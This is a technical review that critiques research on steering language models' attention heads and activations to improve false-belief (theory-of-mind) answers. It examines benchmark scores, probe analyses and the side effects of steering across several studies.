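| Direction | False-belief questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 63.8 | 66.0 |
| Random | 63.3 | 64.3 |
| Transferred from BigToM | 71.0 | 67.9 |

The gain of 7.2 points on false beliefs suggests that the direction isn't tied to BigToM's wording. The overall score rose by only 1.9 points, which raises the question of what happened to the other questions. If the overall score is a plain average and f is the share of false-belief questions, accuracy on the rest changed by

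(1.9 − 7.2f) / (1 − f)

points. This is zero when f is about 0.26. If more than roughly a quarter of the questions were about false beliefs, the model got worse at the others. With a share of 40%, for example, it would have lost 1.6 points on them. Zhu and colleagues don't give the share, or separate scores for true-belief questions, so there is no joint accuracy for ToMi.

The example of Evelyn's belt has the earlier problem too, because the bathtub is both where she thinks the belt is and the first location the story gives for it.

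### Similar directions and sensitive words

To explain why the directions transfer, Zhu and colleagues compared the probes themselves. They measured how closely two directions u and v agree by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of two directions is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Each of Mistral-7B's heads has 128 dimensions, and the cosine of two random directions in a space of that size usually lies between −0.2 and 0.2. In the heads with the most accurate probes, the joint-belief directions from the three BigToM tasks were highly similar. Those from BigToM and ToMi were only moderately similar, which fits the smaller gain on ToMi.

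Steering along two nearly identical directions is nearly the same intervention, so their similarity makes the transfer within BigToM less surprising. It doesn't show what the shared direction represents, since probes trained only to recognise the earlier state would presumably also have similar directions across tasks.

Heads that did well on the BigToM stories also tended to do well on the ToMi stories, with a correlation of 0.86. This mainly shows where the readable information is. Heads in the first layers hold little of it for either set, and some middle-layer heads hold a lot for both. That pattern is enough to produce a high correlation even if a head carries different information for each set.

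Zhu and colleagues' other explanation is based on the token gradients, which were largest for the parts of a story that a reader needs to work out the character's belief. All three BigToM tasks depend on these parts, so a direction that responds to them could help with each task.

A comparison direction would make the analysis more convincing. The oracle's direction should also respond to the event, since the event determines the facts. Only the sentence about noticing separates the character's belief from reality. That sentence also comes last in BigToM's stories, right next to the token where the researchers read the activation, so its position could explain some of its large gradient.

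### Open and closed doors

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* moves the false-belief test to video. Its dataset, GridToM, shows two coloured triangles moving around a grid with three rooms. In one video, the yellow triangle watches the white one enter the red room, then goes into the green room itself. The white triangle then moves to the purple room. If yellow left its door open, it saw the move and believes white is in the purple room. If yellow closed the door, it still believes white is in the red room.

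The researchers drew 27 maps and varied the triangles' starting positions, orientations and routes, which gave 648 scenes. Each scene comes in an open-door and a closed-door version, with a written account of what happens. The models received seven frames from each video. The researchers tested them on 500 scenes and used the other 148 to train and validate probes.

Without steering, several models made the opposite mistake to the one Mistral-7B made on BigToM. Given video and text, GPT-4o answered every false-belief question correctly but only 6.2% of the true-belief questions. Llama-3.3-70B, given the text alone, scored 100% and 0%, as a model would if it always named the earlier state. The researchers suspect that these models have learned the usual pattern of false-belief tests and apply it even when the door is open. Steering towards the earlier state could only reduce accuracy here,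 so GridToM would be a good test of the directions from BigToM.

The researchers instead trained new probes on two models that accept video, LLaVA-Next-Video-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They labeled the examples differently from Zhu and colleagues. For open-door scenes, the probe had to distinguish correct from incorrect statements about yellow's belief. For closed-door scenes, the positive examples used a video with everything outside yellow's room blacked out, and the negative examples used the full video. A probe could therefore do well on the closed-door scenes by detecting whether part of the picture was missing, without detecting what yellow believes.

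They then steered the best heads along these directions, using the same formula as Zhu and colleagues. The table gives true-belief, false-belief and joint accuracy in percent. The second-order questions ask what white thinks yellow believes.

| Model and input | First-order, before | First-order, after | Second-order, before | Second-order, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, video and text | 53.2 / 42.8 / 0.8 | 63.8 / 51.6 / 22.0 | 48.7 / 39.8 / 0.2 | 61.1 / 42.2 / 10.2 |
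| LLaVA, video only | 50.8 / 48.2 / 0.4 | 54.4 / 51.2 / 16.4 | 50.1 / 41.2 / 0.3 | 55.9 / 42.2 / 12.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, video and text | 26.6 / 97.0 / 23.6 | 60.4 / 97.4 / 31.2 | 64.3 / 37.8 / 15.4 | 75.1 / 46.6 / 24.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, video only | 52.2 / 48.6 / 5.2 | 53.8 / 52.2 / 18.6 | 49.1 / 40.0 / 2.1 | 52.1 / 46.0 / 19.5 |

Every score went up, which never happened when Zhu and colleagues steered Mistral-7B or DeepSeek-7B on BigToM. But before steering, LLaVA got about half of each version right and almost no scene right in both, so it must have given the same answer to both versions nearly every time, regardless of the door. Answering at random would have raised its joint accuracy to 25%, and all four of its steered joint scores are below that.

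The share of scenes that a model got wrong in both versions also helps distinguish a real gain from added noise. For LLaVA with video and text, this share rose from 4.8% to 6.6% while joint accuracy rose by 21 points, so the steered model had begun to take the door into account. With video only, the share rose from 1.4% to 10.8% while joint accuracy rose by 16 points. More than half of that 16-point gain could have come from the two answers randomly differing more often. The published results include no random-direction control, which would have shown how much noise alone can raise joint accuracy.

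The results for steered Qwen2-VL can't all be right as printed. If it answered 60.4% of the true-belief versions and 97.4% of the false-belief versions correctly, it got at least 57.8% of the scenes right in both, but the table gives 31.2%. A true-belief score of 33.8% would fit exactly if no scene was wrong in both versions, as was the case before steering. The table gives 33.8 as the gain, so somebody may have confused the score with the gain. The true-belief gain would then be about 7 points instead of 34.

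Some of the errors have little to do with beliefs. LLaVA scored 37.4% and Qwen2-VL 69.4% on simple questions about the videos, such as how many triangles there are and which room one of them entered. A model that misidentifies the room the white triangle entered can't reliably infer where the yellow triangle thinks it went.

The researchers also found that steering towards the protagonist's perspective worked better than steering towards the omniscient one, whereas the protagonist direction had not improved Mistral-7B's performance. These results are compatible because the directions were derived from very different labels. The results suggest that head steering can be refitted to video models, but the researchers didn't test whether one direction works for both text and video.

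### Training one copy of a model through another

The dialogue studies have a more practical aim. A negotiator should make offers that suit what the other side wants, but a model may fail to do this even if it can correctly state the other side's wishes when asked. *COSTOM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) introduces CoSToM, a method meant to close this gap. It tests the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using two datasets of dialogues annotated with each speaker's beliefs, desires and intentions. In NegotiationToM, two campers divide up food, water and firewood. In PersuasiveToM, one speaker tries to persuade the other.

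Neither dataset has pairs of dialogues that differ only in whether somebody noticed a change, so there is no joint accuracy to report. Most of the questions are about what people want and which item they think the other side needs most.

CoSToM uses two copies of the same model:

1. The first copy processes the dialogue, and the researchers save its activations at one layer.
2. They insert these activations into the second copy, which gets a question about the speakers' mental states but not the dialogue itself.
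3. They compare the second copy's answer with the annotated one.
4. They train the first copy to make the annotated answer more likely, and leave the second copy unchanged.

The first three steps alone show from which layers the second copy can answer, and Li, Shi and Deng call this part causal tracing. The fourth step minimises the loss

L = −log P(y | h(x), q)

where x is the dialogue, h(x) the first copy's activations, q the question and y the annotated answer. If the second copy gives the right answer a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3. At 0.9 it is only 0.1. The training signal passes backwards through the frozen second copy and into the first, where it changes adapters in the layers up to the one that supplies the activations.

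An adapter is a small addition to a weight matrix W. The researchers leave W fixed, train two thin matrices, B and A, and use W + BA, up to a constant factor. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

To produce a reply, the trained first copy processes the dialogue, and the second copy receives the first copy's activations with an instruction to negotiate or persuade. Li, Shi and Deng call this steering, but it has no equivalent of a steering vector, because the adapters' effect depends on the dialogue and they can change the activations in many directions at once.

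### What the early layers pass on

These are some of the tracing results for the untrained Llama-3-8B on negotiation, in percent, for one of the two campers:

| Source of the activations | Intention | Desire | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 12.7 | 37.4 | 24.1 |
| Layer 2 | 13.9 | 40.8 | 25.0 |
| Layer 6 | 9.3 | 39.0 | 23.2 |
| Layer 10 | 5.8 | 22.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer 24 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 8.9 |
| "Base" | 18.0 | 39.8 | 19.6 |

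Li, Shi and Deng conclude that the model represents mental states mainly in its early layers. The scores for layer 0 suggest a simpler explanation. At layer 0, the model has barely begun to process the text, and each activation still mostly reflects its own word. Inserting these activations into the second copy is therefore much like giving it the dialogue to read. The second copy can use all its layers to work out what the campers want, so its correct answers don't show that the first copy had already done so.

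The row labeled "Base" supports the same conclusion. The paper doesn't define it, but if it is the model's score when given the dialogue as ordinary text, early activations are about as useful as the text. The drop in later layers is also ambiguous. The information may be lost, or it may be in a form that the second copy can't use, since that copy wasn't trained to accept activations from deep inside another model.

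Linear classifiers trained on the activations also found the most usable information in early layers. This is better evidence than the tracing, because a linear classifier can't do much reasoning itself. The classifiers could still be relying on words such as "water" that go with a particular answer.

Training greatly raised the scores. For the camper in the table, accuracy on desires from layer 24 rose from 2.4% to 51.5%. In the persuasion dialogues, accuracy on the persuader's desire from layer 2 rose from 51.0% to 99.2%, although this question may be easy, since Qwen2.5's "Base" score on it was already 98.5%. Li, Shi and Deng describe the change in deep layers as rescuing representations that would otherwise collapse.

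The training used annotated answers from 1,335 negotiation and 10,355 persuasion examples, so the gains don't show that the model had a usable belief direction beforehand. Zhu and colleagues also needed labels to find their directions, but they didn't change the model's weights, so any effect of their vector had to come from how the existing model responds to it. CoSToM's adapters can create a feature that wasn't there, or learn to carry the wording of the dialogue into deeper layers in a form that the second copy can read. We would expect either to raise accuracy.

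### How good are the replies?

Li, Shi and Deng compared CoSToM with five alternatives:

- **Zero-shot:** the model simply receives the dialogue and the instruction.
- **MindDial, prompted:** the model first writes down what the other speaker believes, wants and intends, and then replies.
- **MindDial, fine-tuned:** the same procedure after training on the annotated questions.
- **Full-layer adapters:** the same training data, with adapters in the second copy as well.
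- **LatentQA:** the second copy learns to answer questions about the first copy's activations.

Three graduate students scored the replies from 0 to 1 for understanding of the other speaker's mental state, for coherence and for strategy. Each table cell lists the scores in that order.

| Method | Negotiation, Llama-3 | Negotiation, Qwen2.5 | Persuasion, Llama-3 | Persuasion, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
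| Zero-shot | 0.17 / 0.43 / 0.46 | 0.14 / 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.52 / 0.31 | 0.15 / 0.52 / 0.31 |
| MindDial, prompted | 0.28 / 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.16 / 0.45 / 0.42 | 0.39 / 0.54 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.61 / 0.52 |
| MindDial, fine-tuned | 0.36 / 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.19 / 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.59 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.64 / 0.72 / 0.66 |
| Full-layer adapters | 0.31 / 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.24 / 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.49 / 0.79 / 0.67 | 0.45 / 0.80 / 0.66 |
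| LatentQA | 0.19 / 0.34 / 0.32 | 0.28 / 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.28 / 0.44 / 0.29 | 0.64 / 0.77 / 0.65 |
| CoSToM | 0.49 / 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.84 / 0.80 |

CoSToM scores highest in every column, and the fine-tuned alternatives learned from the same data, so the labels alone don't explain its lead. Keeping the second copy frozen may be part of the reason, since training a model to answer questions about mental states can make it worse at writing dialogue.

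The largest gains are in the first score, which partly rewards wording. Only accurate replies with explicit phrases such as "You believe that..." get full marks, and replies with no psychological phrasing get zero. A good offer of firewood that doesn't mention anyone's feelings would score poorly. The strategy score depends less on wording, and its gains are smaller, for example from 0.46 to 0.60 for Llama-3 on negotiation.

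Two language models, GPT-5.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, also scored the replies. GPT-5.1 rated full-layer adapters slightly above CoSToM on both coherence and strategy for Llama-3's negotiations. Llama-3.3-70B's reported persuasion scores for fine-tuned MindDial are identical for both base models (0.643, 0.720 and 0.645), which may be a copying error. The test sets had only 100 negotiation and 200 persuasion dialogues, and the results don't include margins of error.

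### Steering towards a known answer

LatentQA's low scores in that table don't fairly measure the earlier work that used it for negotiation. In *Beyond Words*, Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025) also used two copies of a Llama-3 model, but they trained the second copy to read the first and then had the first write the replies. Li, Shi and Deng apparently trained the second copy to answer questions and then had it write the replies.

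Jafari and colleagues first tested what the second copy could extract from activations. In 100 negotiation dialogues, it had to recover how both campers ranked all three items. With activations from layers 5, 15 and 25 of the 8B model, it was right in 31%, 46% and 12% of cases, compared with 2% to 4% for linear probes. Unlike the probes, which used only the last token's activation, the second copy received activations from the whole dialogue and could do some of the reasoning itself.

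The best layer here is in the middle, whereas in CoSToM's tracing it was at the start. Training the second copy probably explains much of the difference. An untrained copy does best with early activations because they resemble its usual input, but a trained one can learn to use later ones. However, the results from haggling over second-hand goods are hard to reconcile with the idea that early layers simply pass on the text. The second copy's estimates of the two sides' prices had an R² above 0.9 (1 would be perfect) from layer 15 but 0 from layer 5, even though the speakers often state prices outright. A few wildly wrong guesses might explain the 0, because R² is sensitive to them.

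To steer the model, the researchers wrote the answer they wanted, such as that water is a high priority for the assistant. They then adjusted layers 0 to 15 of the first copy until the second copy gave that answer. Three language models judged whether the adjusted or the original model's reply was closer to what the human negotiator had actually written. The adjusted 3B model won 67% of the decided comparisons and the 8B model 63%, where 50% would mean no difference. The abstract swaps these two figures, but the researchers also write in the discussion that the smaller model often improved more.

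The researchers took the target answers from the dataset's annotations. When they steered towards an intention, for instance, they used the one that annotators had assigned to the sentence the model was supposed to match. The original model got no such hint. The 67% win rate therefore shows that the method can push replies towards a chosen intention or desire, but it does not show whether the model inferred it. A fairer comparison would have included the same hint in the original model's prompt. CoSToM, by contrast, has to work from the dialogue alone after training.

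Some wins may not involve mental states. In one published success, the original model broke character and said it was a digital assistant with no physical needs, so almost any reply from a camper would have been closer to the human's. The steered models sometimes broke character too. In one failed case, the human negotiator threatened to walk away unless they got two packages of food, and the steered model offered to help with "a hypothetical scenario".

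## What else steering changes

Steering Mistral-7B along the joint-belief direction barely changed its scores on four language tests unrelated to beliefs. That is encouraging, but all four tests are multiple-choice, and research on other steering vectors has found damage that such tests miss. Researchers know less about side effects closer to the task, because the BigToM steering experiments didn't test whether a steered model could still say what was really in Noor's pitcher. Chulo and Joshi looked for changes inside Gemma-3-4B and concluded that emotional processing accounts for its better belief answers. Their data don't show this, and both of their accuracy scores are below chance.

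### Four tests unrelated to beliefs

Zhu and colleagues steered Mistral-7B while it answered questions from four standard benchmarks. MMLU covers school and university subjects. CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatical, MRPC whether two sentences mean the same thing, and QNLI whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The scores are percentages:

| Benchmark | Unsteered | Random | Joint-belief |
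|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.5 | 57.6 | 57.7 |
| CoLA | 70.0 | 70.1 | 71.1 |
| MRPC | 58.8 | 59.2 | 58.9 |
| QNLI | 62.5 | 63.1 | 63.0 |

No score fell, and only CoLA changed noticeably more than it did with a random vector. The largest change in any of MMLU's four subject groups was 0.4 points. If the joint-belief direction worked by generally disrupting the model, we would expect at least the MMLU score to drop.

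CoLA and MRPC are weaker evidence. Roughly 70% of CoLA's sentences are grammatical, and about two thirds of MRPC's pairs are paraphrases. If the scores are plain accuracies, unsteered Mistral-7B did no better than a program that always gives the more common answer, so it showed little ability that steering could have damaged.

The rise on CoLA probably doesn't mean that the direction improves grammar. Benchmark scores were also often slightly above the unsteered ones in *Angular Steering* (2025), whose method rotates activations instead of adding a vector to them. The exception was a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which lost accuracy over about a third of the possible angles.

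Zhu and colleagues ran these checks only on Mistral-7B. DeepSeek-7B would have been a useful second case because steering had pushed its answers towards option a), which could lower its scores on any multiple-choice test. They also don't state how strongly they steered Mistral-7B on the four benchmarks. If they used a weaker setting than on BigToM, the small changes would be less reassuring.

### What a multiple-choice score leaves out

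A common way to score a question with two options is to compare only the probabilities of the two option letters:

score = P(right letter) / (P(right letter) + P(wrong letter))

Suppose an unsteered model gives the right letter a probability of 0.60, the wrong letter 0.30 and everything else 0.10, for a score of 0.67. If steering changes these probabilities to 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97, the score is still 0.67, although the model would now almost never begin its answer with either letter.

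The score also covers only a single token. In free text, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one bad token can derail the rest. If steering had a 1% chance of derailing the text at each token, it would spoil 1% of one-letter answers but 87% of 200-token answers (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

The BigToM answers that Zhu and colleagues published contain signs of this kind of damage. The researchers list 43 answers from Mistral-7B that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. All 43 began with an option letter before steering, and ten had no letter after it. In two true-belief stories, the steered model wrote a letter and then began copying the story from the start. These answers aren't a random sample, so they don't show how common the damage is.

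Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how much damage steering still does when its strength is chosen to avoid damage. Raj applied contrastive activation addition to four models with seven or eight billion weights, including a version of Mistral-7B. Each model was steered towards and away from seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, for a total of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. For each combination, Raj chose the strength that had the largest effect while keeping estimated losses on three multiple-choice benchmarks within a set limit, then tested that setting on new questions.

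With a limit of three percentage points, 40 of the 55 settings that involved any steering kept both their effect and their benchmark scores on the new questions. The same settings did worse on tests that Raj had not used to choose them:

- On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the model solves in writing, accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. Raj used only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations.
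- On ordinary text from Wikipedia, perplexity rose by 6.63% on average. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts each next token, and a rise of this size means that the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 6%. Stronger steering did more damage.
- In 12 of 288 comparisons of free-text answers, at least one answer was still running after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1.

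Free-text results could also contradict multiple-choice results. A hallucination vector worked as intended on questions with two options, but in free text the average hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4, whether Raj steered towards hallucination or away from it.

These were residual-stream vectors for behaviours other than belief, so the figures don't apply to steering a few attention heads in Mistral-7B. But they show that written reasoning can get worse while the MMLU score stays stable, a possibility that Zhu and colleagues' four benchmarks can't rule out.

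Two of Raj's procedures would be easy to adopt for belief steering. Raj chose settings on separate validation questions, and the average effect was nearly the same on new questions (0.124) as on the validation questions (0.125). Raj also tested random vectors scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did, which is a harder test than using random vectors of equal length. Their average effect on the intended behaviour was close to zero.

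### One vector, many behaviours

Steering can change how a model writes even when its abilities stay intact. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* for 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, initiative and admitting uncertainty. They steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B on one behaviour at a time, at five strengths within a range that didn't produce garbled text. Another language model scored every output on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4.

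Steering one behaviour along a learned direction changed about 22 others in Gemma-3-4B and about 33 in Qwen2.5-7B. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. Testing with random vectors can therefore make steering look safer than it is.

One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. It ranged from taking more initiative and explaining more to giving terse answers. Response length explained at most 19% of the effects. The scores come mainly from a single judge model. A second model largely agreed with it, but human raters reproduced its ordering for only four of the fifteen behaviours they checked.

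The similarity between two vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in their effects, partly because the effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine of two directions is the same in either order, so it can't predict both results. Belief directions may also have side effects that comparing their angles wouldn't reveal.

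### What is really in the pitcher?

A selective belief intervention should change the model's answer about Noor's belief without changing its other answers about the story, even though the same vector is added for every question.

The table lists three control questions for the version in which Noor misses the swap. The last two columns show how a model would answer if steering had an unwanted effect, either making it favour "oat milk" everywhere or making it treat every character as if they had missed the swap.

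| Question | Correct answer | "Oat milk" everywhere | Everyone missed the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does Noor believe is in the pitcher? | Oat milk | Oat milk | Oat milk |
| What is in the pitcher now? | Almond milk | Oat milk | Almond milk |
| What did Noor put in it first? | Oat milk | Oat milk | Oat milk |
| What does the coworker believe is in it? | Almond milk | Oat milk | Oat milk |

The question about Noor's belief can't distinguish the three columns because its answer is the same in each. The reality question would reveal a general preference for oat milk. The question about the coworker's belief would reveal a vector that gives every character an outdated view, since the coworker made the swap and knows about it. The memory question also has the same answer in all three columns, but a wrong answer would suggest that steering had damaged the model's record of the story.

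None of the BigToM steering studies reports answers to these questions. Zhu and colleagues asked about the protagonist's belief or next action in both versions of each story. The true-belief version is a partial substitute, and Mistral-7B's lower accuracy there shows that steering wasn't fully selective. But a wrong answer about Noor's belief in that version doesn't tell us whether the model also gets the contents of the pitcher wrong.

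ToMi includes reality and memory questions that could have filled part of the gap, but Zhu and colleagues don't report separate scores for them.

Bortoletto and colleagues steered models on stories in which nothing relevant changes, but the scores are duplicated, so that check is unusable. In GridToM, the video test, researchers also asked about a second character, but they expected steering to improve those answers and did not use them as a control. Steele and colleagues compared belief and reality questions, using swaps instead of a fixed vector, and found that changing the stored colour changed the answers to both.

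In the BigToM experiments, the closest evidence of whether steering affects what Mistral-7B says about the facts of a story is the text it wrote after its chosen option. In 11 of the 33 false-belief stories where steering corrected the answer, the unsteered model had named the right belief under the wrong letter and begun to add that the belief was out of date, for example "but it is actually ruined". After steering, eight of those 11 answers had no such remark, and the other three had only a reference to time, such as "before the power outage". The steered model may have become less likely to mention the facts, or may just have written shorter answers to these questions. Asking it directly about the facts, such as the state of the canvas in one story, would have settled this.

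### Forty-five probes in Gemma-3-4B

Chulo and Joshi asked what changes inside a model when steering improves its answers to belief questions. They built their contrastive vectors from 752 examples, half from true-belief stories and half from false-belief stories. The positive ending was always the character's actual belief, and the endings were plain sentences without option letters. This is a good design because any preference for the earlier state, the present state or one letter should largely cancel out.

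Chulo and Joshi then tested the steered model on 1,000 forward belief items, all false-belief stories, and accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.7%. BigToM has only 200 filled templates, so the items presumably include several versions of the same story, and Chulo and Joshi don't mention keeping the stories used to compute the vectors out of the test.

Chulo and Joshi trained linear probes to detect, inside the model, 45 "cognitive actions" such as questioning an assumption or identifying an emotion. Gemma-3-4B itself wrote 700 short first-person examples of each action, and the probes learned to tell each action from the others. The researchers then applied the probes to the BigToM items with and without steering.

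A reading is the number of layers, from 10 to 20, in which a probe detects its action. An increase of 2.23 therefore means that the probe detected the action in about two more of these eleven layers. The abstract and the results section give different figures, without an explanation:

| Cognitive action | Category | Abstract | Results section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion perception | Emotional | +2.23 | +1.73 |
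| Emotion valuing | Emotional | +2.20 | +0.85 |
| Hypothesis generation | Creative | not given | +1.63 |
| Questioning | Analytical | −0.78 | −1.24 |
| Convergent thinking | Analytical | −1.59 | −1.13 |

Chulo and Joshi took readings after the question, after the right answer and after the wrong one, so the figures may come from different points in the text, but their signs all agree. From this pattern, they conclude that emotional understanding "mediates" successful theory of mind and analytical reasoning doesn't.

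Creative actions had average increases at least as large as emotional ones. The published version, in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), gives increases of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.22 layers for emotional actions at the three points, and 0.35, 0.28 and 0.24 for creative ones. By the same reasoning, creativity would mediate theory of mind at least as much as emotion does. The text gives no figure for "perspective taking", the action closest to the task, which Chulo and Joshi class as analytical.

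It is also unclear what the probes detect in these stories, because they were trained on first-person accounts of everyday life, whereas BigToM's stories are in the third person and rarely mention feelings. Even the probes' accuracy is uncertain. The main text gives an average of 0.78 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but an appendix lists the worst probe at 0.778 and the best at 0.988, which would put the average considerably higher.

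### Both accuracies are below guessing

Each question had two options in random order, and Chulo and Joshi counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right letter a higher probability than the wrong one. Guessing or always choosing the same letter would score about 50%.

A score of 32.5% on 1,000 questions is much too low to come from random guessing. The unsteered model must often have used the story to choose the wrong answer, most likely by naming the actual state. This makes the steered score hard to interpret, because adding noise to a model that is usually wrong moves its accuracy up towards 50%.

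Suppose the model names the actual state in some stories, which is always wrong here, and guesses in the rest. If it guesses in 65% of the stories, it scores 32.5%. If steering confuses it so that it guesses in 93%, it scores about 46.7%. Its score rises by 14 points even though it has become worse at using the story.

The changes in individual answers allow a rough check on whether noise explains the improvement. Chulo and Joshi report that 217 answers went from wrong to right. The net gain was 142, so 75 must have gone from right to wrong. If steering had replaced some answers with coin flips, the 292 changes would have split in proportion to the 675 wrong and 325 right answers at the start, giving about 197 gains and 95 losses. That is a net gain of 102, roughly 70% of the actual one, so noise probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, but it could explain most of it.

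Results on true-belief stories would have helped show whether steering added noise, since noise should lower accuracy on them. Chulo and Joshi used such stories to build their vectors but report no test scores for them. They also report no random-direction control and no steering strength, so it is hard to judge how much the vector disturbed the model.

### Would the gain disappear without the emotion readings?

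Emotional processing mediates the gain only if steering changes the emotional activations and that change improves the answers. Chulo and Joshi measured the change in activations, but its effect on the answers is untested. The activations could rise without contributing to the gain.

The simplest possible explanation for the changed probe readings is that the steering vector overlaps with the probes' weights. The vectors were built for layers 14 to 30, and the readings came from layers 10 to 20. If steering was applied in the layers that had vectors, the probes in layers 14 to 20 were reading activations that already contained the added vector. Adding αv changes the weighted sum inside a probe with weights w by α(w·v), so the emotion probe's reading rises automatically if its weights point partly in the same direction as v. Computing w·v for all 45 probes would show how much of the pattern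 follows from this overlap alone.

The readings may also reflect a side effect common to many steering vectors. Ong and colleagues found that steering almost any behaviour in Gemma-3-4B changes many others, mostly along the same scale from terse to elaborate answers. More hypothesis generation and less convergent thinking (which Chulo and Joshi define as finding the single best solution) would fit a shift towards elaboration. Chulo and Joshi could test this by taking the same 45 readings while steering the model towards a behaviour unrelated to beliefs, such as politeness.

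If emotional processing produced the gain, the emotion readings should have risen most in the 217 stories where the answer became right, and less in the 75 where it became wrong. The existing data could also be used to test this, but the readings given are averages over all 1,000 stories, including 708 where the answer stayed right or stayed wrong.

A direct test would remove the emotional part of the vector and steer with the rest:

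v′ = v − ((v·w) / (w·w)) w

The vector v′ is at right angles to w, so adding it leaves the emotion probe's reading unchanged in that layer. If accuracy still rose to 46.7%, the gain wouldn't depend on a higher emotion reading. Later layers might rebuild the emotional signal, so researchers would have to remove it from each of those layers too. They should also steer along w alone. If that raised false-belief accuracy without lowering true-belief accuracy, emotional processing would be a much more plausible explanation.

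## Repair or a shift towards one answer

Steering could raise false-belief accuracy in two ways. It could make the model rely more on the sentence about whether Noor saw the swap, making "almond milk" more likely when she did and "oat milk" more likely when she didn't. Or it could make "oat milk", the answer that was true before the swap, more likely in both versions, which would raise accuracy on false-belief stories and lower it on true-belief ones.

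For Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, the published scores fit a shift towards answering with the earlier state better than they fit a repair. The two explanations are hard to separate because pushing a model's answers in the same direction on both versions of a story can make both correct, even if the model used to get one wrong.

### Four outcomes for each story

A model can get both versions of a story right, name the actual state in both, name the earlier state in both, or get both wrong. In the last case, the model answers "oat milk" when Noor sees the swap and "almond milk" when she doesn't.

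The three accuracies that Zhu and colleagues published for forward belief are enough to calculate all four shares. For example, true-belief accuracy minus joint accuracy gives the share of stories in which the model named the actual state both times. This counts invalid answers as wrong choices.

| Model | Both right | Actual state in both | Earlier state in both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
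| Mistral-7B, unsteered | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B, joint-belief | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-7B, unsteered | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-7B, joint-belief | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

The two middle columns add up to the share of stories for which the model got exactly one version right. Steering reduced this share from 0.66 to 0.35 for Mistral-7B but raised it from 0.46 to 0.61 for DeepSeek-7B. After steering, DeepSeek-7B named the earlier state in both versions of more than a third of the stories.

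These totals and the published lists of changed answers together show how many stories moved between the columns. With steering, Mistral-7B began answering both versions correctly for between 28 and 31 stories and stopped doing so for at most four. Its answers switched from the actual state in both versions to the earlier state in both for only two stories. DeepSeek-7B began answering both versions correctly for 20 stories and stopped for 19, which raised its joint accuracy by only one point. In 14 of those 19, the steered model named the earlier state both times.

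Mistral-7B's pattern looks like a repair, but some of the gain depends on the grader. It marked 13 unsteered false-belief answers wrong only because of their letter, and three steered true-belief answers wrong because of the text after the right letter. If all 16 answers counted as right, joint accuracy would rise from 0.41–0.44 to 0.58–0.61, a gain of 14 to 20 points instead of 27.

### The same letter is right in both versions

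Joint accuracy is meant to rule out shortcuts, but here it doesn't rule out giving the same letter in both versions of a story. Zhu and colleagues list both versions of sixteen stories, and in all sixteen the right option has the same letter in each version. One is about Cheng, a teacher whose projector loses power. In the false-belief version, the right option, b), is that he believes the projector is ready to use. In the true-belief version, it is again b), that he believes the projector is turned off. If the order of the options were random in each version, all sixteen would match about once in 65,000 tries. The rest of the test very probably has the same layout.

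With this layout, a model that always chose the same letter would get about half the stories right in both versions and the rest wrong in both. Bortoletto and colleagues used the same test stories, so it looks even more likely that their repeated scores of 44% came from always choosing the same letter.

Always answering with the same letter can't explain Mistral-7B's joint accuracy of 0.58, because that would leave about 40% of the stories wrong in both versions, and only 7% were. Letter choice matters more for DeepSeek-7B. Before steering, that model got 17 stories wrong in both versions, and if the layout holds throughout, it had answered b) both times in at least 15 of them. After steering, three of the 17 became right in both versions simply because both answers changed from b) to a). The same change made another story, about a violinist whose brother swaps her violin case, go from right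 in both versions to wrong in both.

### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell two situations apart from how readily they give one of the answers. Here the two situations are that the character saw the change and that the character missed it. The theory assumes that each story gives the model some amount of evidence for naming the actual state. In each situation, this amount follows a bell curve across stories, with a higher average when the character saw the change. The model names the actual state whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

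If TB and FB are the true-belief and false-belief accuracies, the two quantities are:

d′ = z(TB) + z(FB)

bias = (z(TB) − z(FB)) / 2

The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and is 0 for a model that can't distinguish the versions. Bias is positive when the model favours the actual state and negative when it favours the earlier state. For unsteered Mistral-7B, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.33) is −0.44, which gives a d′ of 1.20 and a bias of 1.04.

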